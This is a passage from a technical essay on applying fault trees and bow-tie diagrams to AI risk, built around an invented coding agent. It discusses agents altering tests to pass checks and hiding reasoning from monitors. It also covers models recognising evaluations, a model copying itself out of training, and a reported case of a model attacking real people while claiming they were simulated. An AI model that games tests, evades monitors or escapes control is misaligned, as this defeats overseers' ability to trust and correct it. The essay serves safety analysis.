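D appears twice but is a single event. Replacing the gates gives four rows: {W, C*, R*}, {W, C*, D}, {W, D, R*} and {W, D}. The second and third contain every event in the fourth, so the analyst deletes them, leaving {W, C*, R*} and {W, D}. {W, D} has only two events because the company has no effective check against delayed damage.

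If each check still misses one damaging change in ten, and the reviewer still misses half of what the checker missed, D must apply to about 4.7 percent of damaging changes, and C* and R* must each have a probability of about 5.6 percent:

```
{W, D}         0.001 x 0.047           =  0.000047
{W, C*, R*}    0.001 x 0.056 x 0.056   =  0.000003
Sum                                       0.00005
```

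The total is still 1 in 20,000, but the company can now see where to spend its money. Halving both C* and R* would reduce the risk only to about 1 in 21,000, while halving D would reduce it to about 1 in 38,000.

Analysts have to identify a common cause before they can add it to a fault tree. Ruijters and Stoelinga say that no automated method can find common causes from the tree alone, because they depend on things outside it. Instead, experts look through the cut sets for events that one condition could trigger, which Ruijters and Stoelinga describe as a "quite informal" process. Another option is to give an AND gate a small probability of failing even when its inputs have not all failed. This raises the estimated probability of failure without anyone having to name a cause, but it doesn't show readers what to fix.

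### Order, feedback, degrees and choice

An ordinary fault tree shows which failures must occur but not in what order. Suppose the agent can edit the checker's settings. If it loosens them before submitting a damaging change, the change may pass, but loosening them after the checker has blocked the change doesn't undo the block. An AND gate treats both cases the same way.

Dynamic fault trees add gates that represent the order of events and the dependencies between them. The output of a priority-AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur in order from left to right. A spare gate represents backups that step in one after another and can each serve only one user at a time, such as a stand-in reviewer shared by two teams. A functional dependency gate makes several events occur as soon as a trigger event does, which is another way to draw a common cause. The analyst then looks for cut sequences,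 which are ordered cut sets. Calculating probabilities in dynamic trees can take a lot of computation, because the original method tracks which components have failed and, where it matters, in what order, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of basic events.

Fault trees also cannot contain loops, so they leave out feedback. Reviewers who see months of clean reports from the checker may start to read less carefully. If nobody discovers what they then miss, the record stays clean and they become even less careful. One extension partly represents this by letting the state of one component change the failure rate of another. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's example, when either of two coolant pumps slows down, the other's failure rate doubles. Analysts can also convert a tree into a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the calculation at each time step. The reviewers'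 miss rate this month could then depend on what the checker reported last month.

In an ordinary fault tree, a component has either failed or not, but an extended tree can include degrees of failure. Each of the pumps can be working, slow or stopped, and the cooling fails if either pump stops or both slow down. The example company could use the same extension to distinguish a reviewer who skims a change from one who approves it unread.

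No extension deals as neatly with an agent that chooses its harmful act. Ruijters and Stoelinga define basic events as spontaneous, and the calculations above treat a damaging change as a random error that the checks have their usual chance of catching. An agent that wanted to cause damage and could predict the checks would submit only changes it expected to pass. In the extreme case, both checks miss every damaging change it writes, and the risk is 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times the figure for independent failures, though the tree is again the same.

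Something similar can happen even if the agent intends no harm. If the tests used in its training have the same gaps as the checker's, training may have favoured the faults that the checker misses.

Touzet and colleagues similarly note that someone sending fraudulent e-mails learns from the first hundred failures, so a model that treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance of an eventual success. Some researchers have combined fault trees with attack trees, which set out the steps an attacker could take towards a goal. An analyst can include deliberate acts in these combined trees, but still has to estimate which ones the attacker will choose. A causal influence diagram could help by showing what the attacker would gain from each act, though it would not supply a probability.

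### From superintelligence to deployed models

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an early fault tree for AI. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. This requires all six of the following conditions: such an AI is possible, people build an AI that can improve itself into one, efforts to contain it fail, attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

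Barrett and Baum acknowledged how little anyone knew. Several parts of their tree have an "other" branch for possibilities that nobody had listed, and two gates are labelled "AND/OR?" because they could not tell which was right. One of these gates combines the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in beforehand. If any one measure would be enough for safety, the gate is an AND, because all four must fail. If safety requires all four, the gate is an OR, because a single failure is enough. If each measure independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, the probability of the combined failure is about 6 percent with an AND gate and about 94 percent with an OR gate.

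Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities themselves, because doing so rigorously would have required much more research. Multiplying six probabilities would also have been risky, since the conditions affect one another. They note that if people build the self-improving AI earlier, its growth may be slower and easier to contain, but there will be less time to work out how to make its goals safe. The date therefore affects at least two branches, but the tree has no place to show it.

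Nine years later, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, proposed a method for general-purpose models based on the risk assessments of the nuclear and aerospace industries. They consider standard fault trees insufficient because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with their own failure rates, as engineers divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody included in the tree. In their method, assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge and the things it can act on, tracing how each could lead to harm. They also work backward from types of harm to the features that would make them possible, much as an analyst does in a fault tree.

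The first objection is less serious for the coding agent's tree, because that tree represents the whole agent as one basic event, W, and breaks down only the system around it, whose parts the company knows. The second objection is harder to answer, because an agent that can find new ways past the checks changes the probabilities of C and R as well as W.

Touzet and colleagues include fault trees among several tools that AI developers could adapt. In their example, the top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilising an election. The branches are that AI generates convincing fakes AND human oversight fails to detect them OR AI delivers them to persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify them. This logic is ambiguous when written on one line. By the usual convention, AND binds more tightly than OR, so amplification alone would be enough to destabilise the election.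 They presumably meant that convincing fakes are always necessary. A drawn tree would have removed the ambiguity, because each input has to connect to a particular gate.

Touzet and colleagues favour Bayesian networks for scenarios whose steps affect one another. A network for the coding agent would have an arrow from the checker's result to the reviewer's, with a table of the reviewer's two miss rates, 50 percent for damaging changes that the checker missed and 5.6 percent for those it caught. The analyst has to enter both rates, and so is less likely to assume independence by accident. Larger networks need many more such numbers. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates and the computing required among the method's main limits. They also report that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling,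 although the European Union's Code of Practice calls on developers of the most advanced models to use state-of-the-art methods.

### Where the numbers come from

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer writes that industrial risk assessors usually have years or decades of failure data, while frontier AI labs have benchmarks. Most probabilities in AI risk models therefore come from experts' judgement. Touzet and colleagues recommend collecting these judgements through formal procedures such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's reasoning, and revise their answers. They warn that a recent and vivid failure can lead experts to overestimate the chance of another. Analysts can also enter a range for each event and run thousands of simulations. This shows how uncertain the total is but cannot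 correct ranges that are wrong.

Touzet and colleagues describe one attempt to connect these judgements to test results. Researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult benchmark tasks that a language model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step of a cyberattack. The answers give a probability for that step at each level of performance, but they are still opinions about what a test score means outside the test.

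Wisakanto and colleagues avoid precise figures. Their assessors choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity, and to estimate likelihood they break a scenario into steps:

```
P(harm) = P(capability exists)
          x P(misuse, given the capability)
          x P(harm, given the misuse)
```

The probability of each step after the first is conditional on the step before, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. The bands are sensible when data are scarce, but they are coarse. Both answers for the coding agent fall in a band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which would hide the fivefold difference between them.

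The example company is in a better position than someone estimating the chance of a global catastrophe, because it can plant faults and count how many each check misses. W is harder to estimate, because the company can count only the damaging changes that somebody eventually noticed.

Its checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. The former ExxonMobil engineer calls this a hidden failure and compares it to a flat spare tyre, which the driver discovers only when another tyre goes flat. If an update breaks the checker so that it passes everything, harmless changes will continue to go through as before. Jahanian gives a formula for equipment whose faults come to light only in periodic tests. When repairs are quick, the share of time that such equipment is out of action is:

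```
q = 1 - (1 - e^(-rt)) / (rt)

r: average number of failures per year
t: years between tests
```

Suppose updates break the checker once a year on average and the company tests it every month with planted faults. The checker is then broken about 4 percent of the time, which raises its overall miss rate from 10 percent to about 14 percent. Weekly tests would reduce the time it is broken to about 1 percent.

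### Trees drawn by language models

Drawing a large tree by hand is slow, so engineers have tried giving the job to language models. Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, had GPT-4 analyse four short system descriptions, 15 to 20 times each. It left branches undeveloped and never included the emergency brakes in its tree for an aircraft's braking system. It also confused AND with OR. One aircraft needed both of its air-conditioning packs, so losing either was a failure, but GPT-4 required both to fail. If each pack independently failed one time in ten, the tree would give a 1 percent chance of failure instead of 19 percent. Errors could change from one run to the next, and an analyst typically needed five to ten attempts to get a usable tree. Most users in the research group still preferred this to doing all the work by hand, and newer models may make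 fewer of these mistakes. Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*, propose a more controlled process for nuclear reactors. A language model first lists the system's functions, components and possible failures, an engineer corrects the list, and fixed rules turn it into a tree. The researchers plan to score the result by comparing its minimal cut sets with those of an expert's tree, since two trees can look different and still have the same logic, but they have not yet reported any scores. Even a tree with a perfect score would lack any common cause the expert had missed.

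## How bow-tie diagrams place barriers around an event

The fault tree for the coding agent ends with a damaging change reaching production. A bow-tie diagram puts that event in the middle and adds its possible consequences, so the company can also show engineers reversing the change and customers losing their records.

*Bow-tie analysis* (2019), a guide from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), traces the first bow-ties to a 1979 course in Australia connected with the chemical company ICI, though their exact origin is unclear. Shell adopted the method in the early 1990s, after the 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform, and other companies soon followed.

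### Parts and rules

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something that can cause harm if control of it fails | Changing software that customers use |
| Central event (or top event) | The loss of control over the hazard | A damaging change reaches production |
| Threat | A possible cause of the central event | The agent writes a damaging change |
| Preventive barrier | A safeguard between a threat and the central event | The checker |
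| Consequence | A harm that may follow the central event | Customers lose records |
| Mitigating barrier | A safeguard that prevents or reduces a consequence | Backups |
| Degradation factor (formerly escalation factor) | A condition that weakens a barrier | A deadline makes reviewers hurry |
| Degradation control | A measure against a degradation factor | A daily limit on reviews per person |

For decades, companies drew bow-ties by their own rules. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, and the Energy Institute then proposed common rules. The rules in CCPS's *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) are recommendations, because the book belongs to a series on techniques that are not yet standard practice or that the industry has not agreed on.

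*Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper about the book, gives the most important rule, that a barrier must be "effective, independent and auditable". An effective preventive barrier can stop the threat completely when it works. An independent barrier does not depend on the threat or on other barriers along the same line. Auditable means that someone can check whether the barrier works. A barrier that has to respond to events also needs a way to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. An emergency valve is only part of a barrier because it needs a sensor and a controller to close it.

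Training and audits do not count as barriers, since neither can stop an accident by itself. *Common Bow Tie Errors and How CCPS Concept Book Rectifies* lists drawing human error as a threat among the usual mistakes. A reviewer's tiredness, for example, does not put a damaging change into the code, so it belongs beneath the reviewer's box as a degradation factor.

### The coding agent's bow-tie

The company's software also uses packages written by outsiders, which programmers call dependencies. An attacker could hide malicious code in one of them, and the company would install it with the next update. This gives the bow-tie a second threat, with its own barriers. Here is the left half, followed by the right half:

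```
THREATS                  PREVENTIVE BARRIERS

The agent writes a   ---[checker]-------[reviewer]---+
damaging change                             :        |

deadlines    +--- A DAMAGING CHANGE

|    REACHES PRODUCTION
An attacker corrupts ---[package scan]--[approval]---+
a dependency

                         MITIGATING BARRIERS              CONSEQUENCES

                     +---[rollback]--[backups]----------- Records lost
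A DAMAGING CHANGE    |
REACHES PRODUCTION --+---[incident response]------------- Data stolen
                     |
                     +---[rollback]---------------------- Service offline
```

Rollback, which restores the previous version of the software, stops a script from deleting more records but does not recover those already deleted, so the company also needs backups. Neither helps once an attacker has copied customer data, so the company also needs an incident response team to cut off the attacker and warn the customers. The company's goal structure and fault tree included none of these safeguards.

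The rollback box is incomplete under the detect-decide-act rule because the company's tool for reversing changes does nothing until an alarm goes off and an engineer decides to use it. If a script waits several days before deleting anything, no alarm will sound until the damage has begun.

The company can also give every barrier an owner:

| Barrier | Owner | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Tools team | An update breaks it |
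| Reviewer | Product engineers | Deadlines |
| Package scan | Security team | Its list of known malicious packages is out of date |
| Approval of package updates | Product engineers | Deadlines |
| Rollback | Product engineers | The engineer on call is busy |
| Backups | Database team | Nobody has practised restoring them |
| Incident response | Security team and product engineers | The people it needs are fixing the service |

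Naming an owner for each barrier matters because developers often regard a risk as someone else's problem. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, and 15 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their job. One developer's agent relied on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability that the other team did not consider a priority, so the developer's team had to work around it. If each barrier had a named owner, the company would know whom to ask, though that person might still lack the time or authority to fix the problem.

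### Shorthand for two trees

Slater and Hill describe the bow-tie as a much simpler version of a combined fault tree and event tree, with the fault tree on the left. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) explains that a barrier stands for an AND gate, because a failure gets through only if it occurs and the barrier also fails. The separate threat lines meet at an OR gate. The left half of the coding agent's bow-tie therefore has two minimal cut sets. In one, the agent writes a damaging change and both the checker and the reviewer miss it. In the other, an attacker corrupts a dependency, the scan misses it and an engineer approves it.

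A bow-tie leaves out the gates beneath each barrier. In the earlier fault tree, the delayed script D was a single event that defeated both the checker and the reviewer. In a bow-tie, the author can write "delayed damage" under each barrier as a degradation factor, but the reader has to notice that both labels refer to the same thing. A bow-tie also has no AND gate to join two threats, so it cannot show damage that occurs only when a change by the agent is combined with a particular version of a dependency.

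The right half abbreviates an event tree. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), an event tree starts from one event and branches according to whether each safeguard succeeds or fails. Here is one for a script that deletes records, with invented probabilities:

```
Rolled back       Backup
within an hour?   works?       Outcome                              Probability

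yes (0.6)         yes (0.9)    Brief disruption, records restored      0.54
                  no  (0.1)    An hour's deletions are permanent       0.06
no  (0.4)         yes (0.8)    Long disruption, records restored       0.32
                  no  (0.2)    Days of deletions are permanent         0.08
```

The backup fails more often after a slow rollback because the company has had time to overwrite its good copies. The bow-tie has one line for all four outcomes and one box for the backup, so it doesn't show this dependence or the smaller loss in the second row.

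Some extensions restore part of this. *ReSonAte* (2021), a method for estimating an autonomous system's risk while it operates, lets a barrier's chance of success depend on current conditions. The coding company could, for example, estimate a lower chance of success for its reviewers in the week before a launch. But ReSonAte's bow-ties are meant for linear chains of events and can't represent more complex interactions.

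### Many boxes, one team

Product engineers own three of the seven barriers in the coding company's table and share a fourth. If most of these engineers are ill or working on a launch, both preventive lines and all three mitigating lines weaken at the same time. The drawing shows their work in five separate boxes (rollback appears twice), so a reader would discover the overlap only from the list of owners.

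*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at a dam. The central event is losing control of the gates that release water from the reservoir. The barriers include intrusion detection, checks on whether sensor readings are plausible, and alarms for the operators. These look independent in the diagram, but an attacker who gets into the control network might defeat all of them. The researchers found this by reviewing an ordinary bow-tie and asking what a deliberate attacker could do. They recommend a separate search for shared networks, passwords and software, a step that traditional bow-tie practice does not typically include.

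A long row of boxes can also look safer than a short one. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a drilling contractor's bow-tie with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating barriers, and warn that such a diagram can lead managers to believe an accident is impossible. Diagrams that follow the rules for barriers usually show one to five for each threat.

The coding company could fill a row with "unit tests", "AI review", "checker's report", "reviewer training", "review checklist" and "human approval". Under the rules, these six boxes are at most two barriers, the checker and the reviewer. Even these may not count as two, because they are not independent. The reviewer reads the checker's report first and, in the earlier example, misses half of the damaging changes that the checker missed. Neither is effective against delayed scripts. An honest author would give those scripts their own threat line with no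 barriers on it. A board would probably notice that empty line sooner than a footnote about miss rates.

Numerical scores for barriers don't solve this. Johnson and colleagues report that some companies tried scoring and gave it up, and that people may game the scores. They prefer colours that show a barrier's current condition, including white for "no data". They also want people in review meetings to ask whether it is safe to keep operating, because updating the diagram doesn't reduce the risk unless somebody acts on it.

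### Where to put the centre

The same safeguard can be prevention or mitigation, depending on which event the author puts in the middle. Koessler and Schuett's introductory example is a factory whose central event is a product that does not meet its requirements. Inspecting products before they leave the warehouse is then a reactive control, although customers would probably call it prevention. The coding company has at least three choices:

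| Central event | Preventive barriers | Mitigating barriers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a damaging change | Repaired training tests, read-only test files | Checker, reviewer, rollback, backups |
| A damaging change reaches production | Checker, reviewer | Rollback, backups, incident response |
| Customers permanently lose records | Checker, reviewer, rollback, backups | Warning and compensating customers |

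The first choice makes the company consider how it trained the agent, but it removes the corrupted dependency from the diagram because the agent didn't write it. The third lets the company claim four preventive barriers without adding anything, and it removes stolen data from the diagram. Frempong-Kore and colleagues chose a point where the operators can no longer reliably control the water but the flood has not yet happened. The second choice is the closest equivalent for the coding agent, and it keeps both threats and all three consequences.

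Some accidents have no single point at which control is lost. If reviewers gradually trust the agent more, until they approve everything, the company may never be able to say when it lost control. This is one reason *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets bow-ties aside.

### Evidence from other industries

The popularity of bow-ties in several industries is not evidence that they prevent accidents. Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis how to guide* (2024), written for Britain's health service, summarises a study of nine incidents in an intensive care unit. The researchers found 52 barriers the unit could have added for moving patients within the hospital, 15 for breathing tubes that came out unexpectedly and 12 for communication, and they made 37 practical recommendations. This is good evidence that a bow-tie can help people find gaps, but the figures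 do not show whether patients were safer afterwards. Also, 52 is so many that the researchers probably used a looser definition of a barrier than CCPS does.

Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, says its bow-ties have promoted a shared understanding of risks and supported safety work in Britain and abroad, though it is assessing its own project, which it is now redeveloping. In its guidance, the CAA calls a finished bow-tie a snapshot that needs reviewing as operations change and new safety information comes in. A software company that often updates its agent would therefore have to redraw its bow-tie often.

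*Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) uses a bow-tie to trace how safety and security barriers interacted to cause Facebook's outage in October 2021. The researchers drew the diagram after the outage and describe it as incomplete, so it does not show whether a bow-tie drawn beforehand would have included that interaction.

### Bow-ties for AI

Koessler and Schuett recommended bow-ties to AI developers in 2023. They argued that most other techniques give little information about safeguards, so a bow-tie gives a fuller picture of the risk. A bow-tie is also quick to draw, easy to explain to managers and auditors, and useful for finding gaps. They suspected that fault trees and event trees alone were too simple for catastrophic AI risks, so their support for a simplified combination of the two is slightly odd. But they recommended it as a starting point, to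 be followed by a more demanding method where the interactions are complex. They thought it unsuitable for risks such as competition between developers. They also warned that a bow-tie may only record what people already know, and that some bow-ties would be useful to attackers.

In one example, the central event is a model copying itself during or just after training. The model might have access to spare hardware or persuade someone to grant it. The preventive controls include cutting the model off from outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. The consequences include copies that nobody can find or switch off, and the reactive controls include software that detects copies and, again, limits on physical access. If the model made its copy by defeating the access limits, a second box for them on the right of the diagram may add little. The two boxes are separate barriers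 only if they represent different limits, such as those on the training machines and those on the machines where a copy might run.

By 2026 some AI developers had drawn bow-ties, at least for researchers. Lee and colleagues asked each of their 35 participants to draw one for a risk that the participant's team had tried to reduce. Fourteen participants described checks on the agent's work, often by another model, and seven described workflows in which a person confirms or revises the agent's actions. One designed the agent so that "whatever the agent does can be undone", which is a form of the rollback barrier. Many of these controls might not pass CCPS's test of being effective and auditable, because the developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether their controls worked. The study does not show whether IBM uses bow-ties in its own risk assessments.

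Standards offer AI developers little specific help. Koessler and Schuett took the bow-tie method from IEC 31010, a general standard on risk assessment techniques. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems and that established risk methods have been used comparatively little on frontier AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* says that there is no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI yet.

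### Estimating the chance of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 uses a bow-tie to estimate the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It has six threats, each with two or three preventive barriers. The last column here multiplies the preprint's most likely values:

| Threat | Chance before barriers | Preventive barriers, with their chance of failing | Chance of getting through |
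|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | Containment 60%, limits on computing power 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | Tests and audits 50%, international governance 55%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | Corrigibility training 60%, monitoring and interpretability 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
| Loss of corrigibility (the AI no longer accepts correction) | 12% | Oversight and value updates 55%, monitoring and interpretability 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
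| Subverted off switch | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, redundant kill switches 60%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | Access controls 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

These add up to about 12.4 percent. The preprint also gives each input a range and runs 1,000 simulations, with a median result of 12.8 percent and a 90 percent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 percent. The right side of the diagram shows six consequences: collapsing infrastructure, social and economic breakdown, shortages, permanent non-human values, human marginalisation or extinction, and cascading global failures. Thirteen mitigating barriers, such as emergency shutdown protocols and decentralised infrastructure, sit between the central event and these consequences.

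In the sensitivity analysis, the total depends most on the chances of the six threats, which are very hard to estimate. Moving all six to the ends of their ranges changes the total to 8.2 or 17.9 percent, while doing the same for the alignment techniques changes it to 11.5 or 14.1 percent. Governance, off switches and access controls matter less.

The preprint takes its inputs from surveys, books, papers and web posts, many of which do not contain the numbers it takes from them. For example, the notes for redundant kill switches give "no direct quote" for a failure rate of 50 to 70 percent, which the preprint infers from a general argument that power-seeking AI would resist shutdown. The preprint also notes that its result agrees with expert estimates, but it used some of those estimates to set its inputs.

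Adding the six lines is correct only if the threats do not overlap, and the preprint assumes that they overlap very little. But a deceptively aligned model hides its aims, most likely to stop people from correcting them, so it has probably lost corrigibility too. Corrigibility training is a barrier on the deceptive alignment line, and its failure is nearly the same as the threat on the next line. A power-seeking model might well also disable its off switch. The preprint's full name for loss of corrigibility is "irreversible value lock-in", and a very similar lock-in appears as a consequence on the right side of the diagram. If deceptive alignment already covers every case of lost corrigibility, the total falls to about 11 percent.

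The assumption that barriers fail independently matters much more. The 17 preventive boxes contain only 11 different safeguards, because several appear on two or three lines. Safeguards on the same line may also fail for the same reason. A model that can fake corrigibility in training may also be able to fool the people monitoring it. In the extreme case, all the barriers on a line fail whenever its most reliable one does. With the preprint's failure rates, the chance of the event through deceptive alignment then rises from 2.7 to 9 percent, and the total chance from about 12 to 38 percent. The preprint states that it does not model correlated failures and recommends testing for them.

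The interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent is narrow for a similar reason. Each simulation draws every input separately, so high values tend to cancel out low ones. The total would be about 4 percent if every input were at the optimistic end of its range, and about 30 percent if every input were at the pessimistic end. Experts who are too optimistic about one safeguard may well be too optimistic about the others, and the interval does not reflect that possibility.

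The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and cites this as evidence that mitigation would work in most scenarios after a loss of control. But the figure is low mainly because the formula multiplies each severity by the chance of losing control, which is only about one in eight. Without that factor, the result is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could all happen together.

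## Which AI failures each notation shows and misses

A company could draw all four diagrams correctly and still leave most of the six failures out of them. Here are the grades:

| Failure | CID | GSN | Fault tree | Bow-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Required once the test files are a node | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Pursuing something other than the score | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
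| Evaluation awareness | Optional | Optional | Optional as an event, not expressible as weak evidence | Optional as an event, not expressible as weak evidence |
| Common cause | Required once both checks are nodes | Optional | Optional | Required for barriers on the same line |
| Missing hazard | Not expressible | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Pressure inside the organisation | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

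Each "required" is conditional, because authors choose what goes into their diagrams. A CID that contains only the edit, the score and an arrow between them follows all the rules but shows nothing about cheating. If the author adds the test files and the agent can rewrite them, the rules require an arrow from the edit to the test files. This requirement covers only tampering, because the rules don't require the author to split the code node to show code that works only for the tested inputs.

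A fault tree that omits a cause is wrong, but including reward hacking in one is still optional because an OR gate has no empty slot to show that a cause is missing. Anyone drawing a CID has to decide whether to connect each pair of nodes already in the diagram.

A CID must include anything that could make both the checker and the reviewer miss a change, because its background variables have to be independent. But an author can satisfy this rule without helping the reader much. Delayed damage, for example, is a property of the code, so the author can draw arrows from the code to both verdicts and never mention delays. The bow-tie's independence rule has a similar weakness. The author can satisfy it by merging the two boxes into one, which removes the false impression of two safeguards but doesn't explain what they share. The rule also doesn't apply to boxes on different lines, such as the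 five that depend on the product engineers. Fault trees have the clearest way to draw a common cause, but their rules still allow an AND gate over two events whose common cause isn't drawn.

Fault trees and bow-ties can express an agent's goals. Barrett and Baum's tree has a branch for failed attempts to give an AI safe goals, and the loss-of-control bow-tie includes power-seeking as a threat. But a goal in one box does not change the other boxes, such as the miss rate of reviewers whom the agent has reason to confuse.

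A CID cannot show a hazard that nobody has thought of, because each circle is a variable with a set of possible values, and nobody can list the values for an unknown hazard. A GSN argument can include the goal that the hazard log is complete. A fault tree can have an "other" branch, and a bow-tie can have a line for other threats, though its author could not honestly put a barrier on that line.

GSN has no "not expressible" cells because a goal can contain any sentence. This flexibility is useful to an author who already knows what to write. The bow-tie's degradation factor is the most suitable symbol for pressure inside the organisation. A deadline that makes reviewers hurry is a typical example.

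### When the agent recognises the test

A CID can represent evaluation awareness with a chance node for "test or real use" and an information edge from it to the agent's decision. A fault tree can show the pre-release test as a safeguard that fails because the agent recognised the test, and a bow-tie can show that recognition as a degradation factor. But neither a fault tree nor a bow-tie has a symbol for the evidence behind a number, and evaluation awareness does most of its harm by making that evidence unreliable.

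Suppose the company gives the coding agent 10,000 test tasks to estimate how often it writes damaging changes, and finds ten, or 1 in 1,000. An engineer later discovers that the agent recognised 9,000 of the tasks as tests, and that all ten damaging changes came from the other 1,000. If the agent never thinks it is being tested in production, the better estimate is 1 in 100. With the same two checks, the chance of a damaging change reaching production rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, or from one a year to ten. Only the number under one event in the fault tree changes, and the bow-tie and the GSN diagram stay the same.

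Even that estimate may be wrong, because the tasks the agent recognised may also have been easier. It would be better to change the agent's awareness and keep the tasks the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments of this kind, in which models did more covert harm when evaluation awareness was removed and less when it was added. This suggests that some good test results occur only because the model recognised the test.

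The example company could add the goal "the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use" above its test report and support it with an experiment like this. Such experiments need access to the model's internals. The company has this access because it trained the agent, but a customer or regulator usually does not. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need it, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless until deployment.

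Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96 percent of episodes in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The figure doesn't show how often the model decided that it was in a test, or whether it then behaved differently. At that rate, a comparison of episodes with and without such thoughts would have only 4 percent of the episodes in the second group.

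It also matters how often a model suspects a test during real work, because a model that always suspects one might behave the same way in tests and in real work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated research-assistant work inside an AI lab and examined whether earlier models could tell evaluation from deployment.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026)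 objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer, or by how much. That estimate is more important to a safety case than the 43 percent figure.

What a model writes does not reliably show whether it knows it is being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 percent and 11 percent. OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

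The opposite mistake is to excuse bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluation awareness therefore gives more reason to doubt good results than bad ones.

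Anthropic's August risk report lists this problem among its limitations on page 68. The claim it threatens most directly is probably Claim 3.4, on page 45, which uses Anthropic's alignment assessment as a reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. In GSN, a challenge arrow could connect the doubt to the evidence for that claim, so readers would not have to make the connection themselves.

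### From an incentive to a single circle

Information can also get lost between diagrams, even if each one is correct. Suppose the example company starts with the incentive in its CID and carries it into a fault tree and then a goal structure:

```
CID           [edit] --> (test files) --> <score>
                   |
                   |    lost: why the agent would alter a test
                   v
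Fault tree    T: the agent alters a test so that its change passes
                   |
                   |    lost: the assumption that T is independent
                   v
Result        1 in 15,000
                   |
                   |    lost: the range of uncertainty
                   v
GSN           Sn4  Fault tree report
```

In the CID, the agent alters tests because this raises its score. In the fault tree, T is a basic event with a probability, like a valve that sometimes sticks. If the company blocks one way of altering tests, an analyst who sees only the tree may lower T's probability. An analyst who also sees the CID will expect the agent to look for another way, because altering tests would still raise its score. A note on T could record that the agent chooses this event because it raises the score, and that the probability should be estimated again whenever the reward,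 the checks or the file permissions change.

To get the result, the analyst needs numbers, which are again invented. The agent writes a damaging change once in 1,000 changes. It alters a test in 4 percent of all changes, which gets the change past the checker. Otherwise, the checker misses one damaging change in ten. The reviewer misses half of whatever the checker passes. If T is independent of whether the change is damaging, the result is about 1 in 15,000. But the agent has most reason to alter a test when its code would fail, so T may be far more common among damaging changes. If it occurs in 40 percent of them:

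```
T independent:         0.001 x (1 - 0.96 x 0.9) x 0.5  =  0.000068   (1 in 15,000)
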